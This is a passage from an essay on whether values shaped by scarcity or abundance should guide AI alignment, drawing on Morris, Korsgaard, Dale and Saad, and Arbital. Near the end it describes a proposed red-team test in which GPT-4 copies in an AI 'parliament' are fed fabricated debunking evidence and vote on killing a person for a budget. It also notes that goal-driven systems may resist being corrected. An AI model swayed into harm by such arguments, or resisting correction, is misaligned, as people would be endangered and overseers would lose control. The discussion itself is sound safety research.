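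Differences among farming societies give some support to Morris's claim that technology shapes values. A commenter on a LessWrong review of his book *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* points out that farming societies' technology affected how they treated women. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013) that people whose ancestors farmed with the plough have less equal views about men and women today. The effect also appears among the children of immigrants, who live in modern economies and have never used a plough. This counts against the idea that each age gets the values it needs, because these values have outlasted the conditions that made them useful.

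Morris's theory bears on the fourth premise. If values are authoritative because they suit their age, today's values are right for today and wrong for whatever economy comes next. An AI designer should then work out which values will succeed in an automated economy and give the AI those. But in such an economy, the societies that succeed might be those that spend nothing on people who can no longer work. Morris uses "needs" to mean what helps a society survive and spread, and a society can do both while most of its members are miserable.

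The philosopher Christine Korsgaard was one of four people who responded to Morris in the same volume, with *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self* (2015). In her earlier lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, she argued that showing that people invented something doesn't show that it isn't real. People invented marriage, for example, but a husband who abandons his sick wife has still broken a real obligation. Likewise, Morris could be right about why industrial societies came to believe in equality, and equality could still be worth defending in an economy that no longer rewards it.

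### Whether a value's origin discredits it

Some philosophers think a value's origin can discredit it. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a reason to hold it. Michael Dale and Bradford Saad adapt this example from the philosopher Richard Joyce in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024) to explain evolutionary debunking arguments. Proponents of these arguments claim that natural selection shaped people's values without regard to whether those values were correct, so people have no good reason to trust them.

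One could extend Dale and Saad's argument about evolution to upbringing, but it would not help anyone choose between priorities formed in poverty and those formed in comfort. If Marek puts income first only because his family was poor, and would have put freedom first if his family had been rich, perhaps neither he nor an AI should trust his ranking. The same argument applies equally to Lena, who puts freedom first because her family was comfortable. If having a cause were enough to discredit a priority, it would discredit all of them.

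The argument has to be more selective. Dale and Saad distinguish local debunking arguments, which target particular values, from global ones, which target all values of some kind. The test is whether the cause would have produced the belief even if the belief were false. The pill would have, but going hungry teaches people something true about how bad hunger is, so Marek's experience may make him a better judge of it than Lena. It doesn't make him a better judge of free speech if he has never been able to speak freely.

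Dale and Saad show that a value can be challenged even if no truth about priorities exists independently of people's attitudes. On that view, what is good for Marek depends on his own attitudes, so a different childhood would have made different things good for him. For example, suppose a person thinks that wasting food is always wrong, and that moral truth is whatever people would accept after reflection with full information. If people would drop the belief about food once they understood its evolutionary origin, it is false by the person's own standard.

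Their example of a rule against wasting food fits the case of guaranteed abundance. The rule makes sense when food is scarce. If machines could produce any amount of food at no cost, some people would drop the rule, and others would keep it out of respect for food or for those who once went without. Learning where the rule came from wouldn't force either group to change its mind, but it would give them a reason to reconsider what the rule is for. Whether they kept the rule would then depend on what they found.

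Dale and Saad also point out that debunking could affect whose preferences an AI uses. If some people's preferences rest on discredited beliefs about outsiders, a designer might exclude those people's preferences. But this would give great power to whoever decides which beliefs are discredited, and the people excluded would have good reason to object.

### When the choice of conditions doesn't matter

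None of these answers identifies the right conditions without a prior judgement about what is good for people. Elster and Nussbaum rely on such a judgement when they call some preferences distorted, while Hanson's and Morris's theories are about which values succeed, not which are good. These answers therefore do not refute the fourth premise for values that would differ across the candidate conditions.

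An AI doesn't need to choose between conditions that produce the same values. Parents who grew up poor and parents who grew up rich both want their children to live, and it is hard to think of realistic conditions that would change this. An AI could act on that shared wish without deciding whose childhood was better. The argument that a choice is necessary is strongest for rankings, such as how much income to give up for a freer workplace. The postmaterialism index measures rankings of this kind. The argument is much weaker for whether people want security and freedom at all, since most want both.

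### What follows for forecasting

A forecaster can ignore the fourth premise. To predict whether voters in 2050 will accept slower growth in return for cleaner cities, a forecaster needs to know what conditions those voters will have lived in and how people respond to such conditions, but doesn't need to decide whether the voters will be right.

The size of the forecasting error therefore depends on how far conditions move. Conditions in Western Europe stayed within a familiar range between 1970 and 1999, and a simple forecast based on generational replacement was only about 6 points too high at the end of that period. For a society with an income of $1,280,000 per head, the two models in the table above differ by 50 points, though both fit the data perfectly, so a forecaster could honestly report that range but not a single number within it.

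### What follows for idealizing extrapolation

An idealizing AI needs more than a prediction of what people will value in the future. Arbital rejects asking an AI what civilisation will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI would affect the answer. Even without its influence, people might by then have accidentally put themselves into permanent bliss while trying to modify their own brains. Arbital instead proposes specifying which kinds of change count as progress, such as those that come from learning new facts. This leaves the effects of upbringing in place, so if Marek learns every relevant fact and still puts material goods first, the AI will treat that as what he wants.

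Arbital uses a theory of what "right" means to defend starting from actual people. When someone uses the word, it refers to whatever that person, as they are at the time, would want after extrapolation, and it keeps that meaning even if something later changes their mind. Changing everyone's brains so that they wanted to murder would therefore not make murder right. On this theory, the fourth premise is false for any one person. When Marek asks what is right, he is asking about his own extrapolated wishes, so nobody has to choose a childhood for him.

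The difficulty returns when an AI serves more than one person. If Lena and Marek still have different weights after extrapolation, they mean slightly different things by "right", and neither can show the other to be mistaken. The AI can act where they agree, but where they disagree, a designer must decide how much each person counts. If most people alive grew up insecure, giving everyone an equal say gives most of the influence to values formed in insecurity. That may well be fair, because these people have a claim to be heard, which would hold even if insecurity were a poor way to learn what matters.

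### Sampling more conditions

Developers could at least avoid learning values from a narrow group. If most people who compare a chatbot's answers are young adults from a few countries, the chatbot may learn one generation's priorities as if they were humanity's. A better sample would include people of the same age who grew up in different conditions, and people from similar childhoods who now live in different ones. Researchers could then see which priorities vary with upbringing, which vary with present conditions and which hardly vary.

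Even with a wide sample, the average depends on how responses are weighted. Suppose 80% of people live in insecure conditions and score -40 on the index, and 20% live in secure conditions and score +10. Counting each person equally gives an average of -30, while counting each set of conditions equally gives -15. The first method gives every person an equal say, while the second keeps the more common conditions from dominating the result. Under either method, no sample can include anyone who has lived a whole life in guaranteed abundance.

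### Extrapolating the response

Instead of storing a person's current ranking, an AI could learn how the ranking changes with circumstances. Suppose Lena's two weights are equal and Marek's weight on material goods is five times his weight on expressive goods, as in the formula with *h* = 1. With expressive goods still at 5, she changes her ranking when she has 5 material goods and he changes his when he has 25:

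| Material goods | Lena puts first | Marek puts first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Material goods | Material goods |
| 20 | Expressive goods | Material goods |
| 200 | Expressive goods | Expressive goods |

The two people's responses agree in poverty and in abundance, and their upbringing makes a difference only in between. A survey taken when both have 20 would record a disagreement and might suggest that an AI must choose between them. If abundance is coming, the AI may not need to decide whose childhood was the better guide to this ranking.

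The result depends on the formula's shape. If hardship left Marek with a need for reserves that never diminishes, each additional unit of material goods is always worth 0.25 to him, so he never changes his ranking and the disagreement lasts. We might not be able to tell which kind of person he is from observations between 2 and 20.

To help find out whether material security changes people's values, researchers could give a guaranteed income to a random half of a group and ask both halves to rank income against other goals before and afterwards. Few studies of material security have done this. But most such payments end after a few years, and participants who know this may save the money and remain as cautious as before. An experiment would come closer to testing security if the payments lasted for life, and closer still if everyone in a town received them, since people also respond to how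 their neighbours live.

This remedy directly improves forecasts. In idealizing extrapolation, it shows more accurately what each person would prioritize under each set of conditions, but a designer must still choose which conditions to use when those priorities differ.

### Leaving later generations free to revise

If nobody can settle the choice now, an AI could leave it open. Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much in response to debunking arguments, because a bad response could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a correct one wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from many mistakes but mustn't adopt a goal that destroys their future. For the same reason, they want people to be able to correct the AI's mistakes.

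They propose a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which acts only if a large share of its members agree. An argument that misleads one member probably won't mislead all of them, so the parliament should mostly err by failing to act. In one suggested test, three copies of the language model GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common-sense morality. The copies receive fabricated evidence that people's belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons that discredit it, then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget. This version of the parliament passes the test if at least one member votes against the killing.

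A designer could also give the parliament's members different assumptions about upbringing. One member might speak for people as they are, another for the same people after a secure childhood, and a third for people used to scarcity. The parliament would act only on the priorities that all the members share.

Dale and Saad admit that inaction isn't always the safe choice, such as in combat or when driving on a motorway. Poverty may be another example. If the members can't agree on how to weigh growth against freedom, and so do nothing, their inaction harms people who are hungry now. Keeping an AI correctable is also difficult, because many goals give a system a reason to stop anyone from changing them.

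Protecting the future from bad changes in values conflicts with leaving it free to make good ones. If designers tie an AI permanently to the values of the 2020s, those values can override what people want centuries later. If the AI instead follows whatever people want at the time, values can drift in any direction, and the AI's own influence may add to the drift. Using an average of people's values over the previous hundred years would slow the drift but not stop it.

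A reasonable middle course is for an AI to wait for agreement before helping with decisions that are hard to undo, but not before helping with those that are easy to undo. A later generation that thinks its predecessors gave too much weight to income can vote for shorter working hours, but it can't easily restore a trait that earlier parents removed from the whole population, or reduce its numbers humanely once growth has brought everyone close to subsistence. Waiting for agreement on the hard-to-undo decisions would leave people who had more secure or less secure childhoods able to reach a different view.
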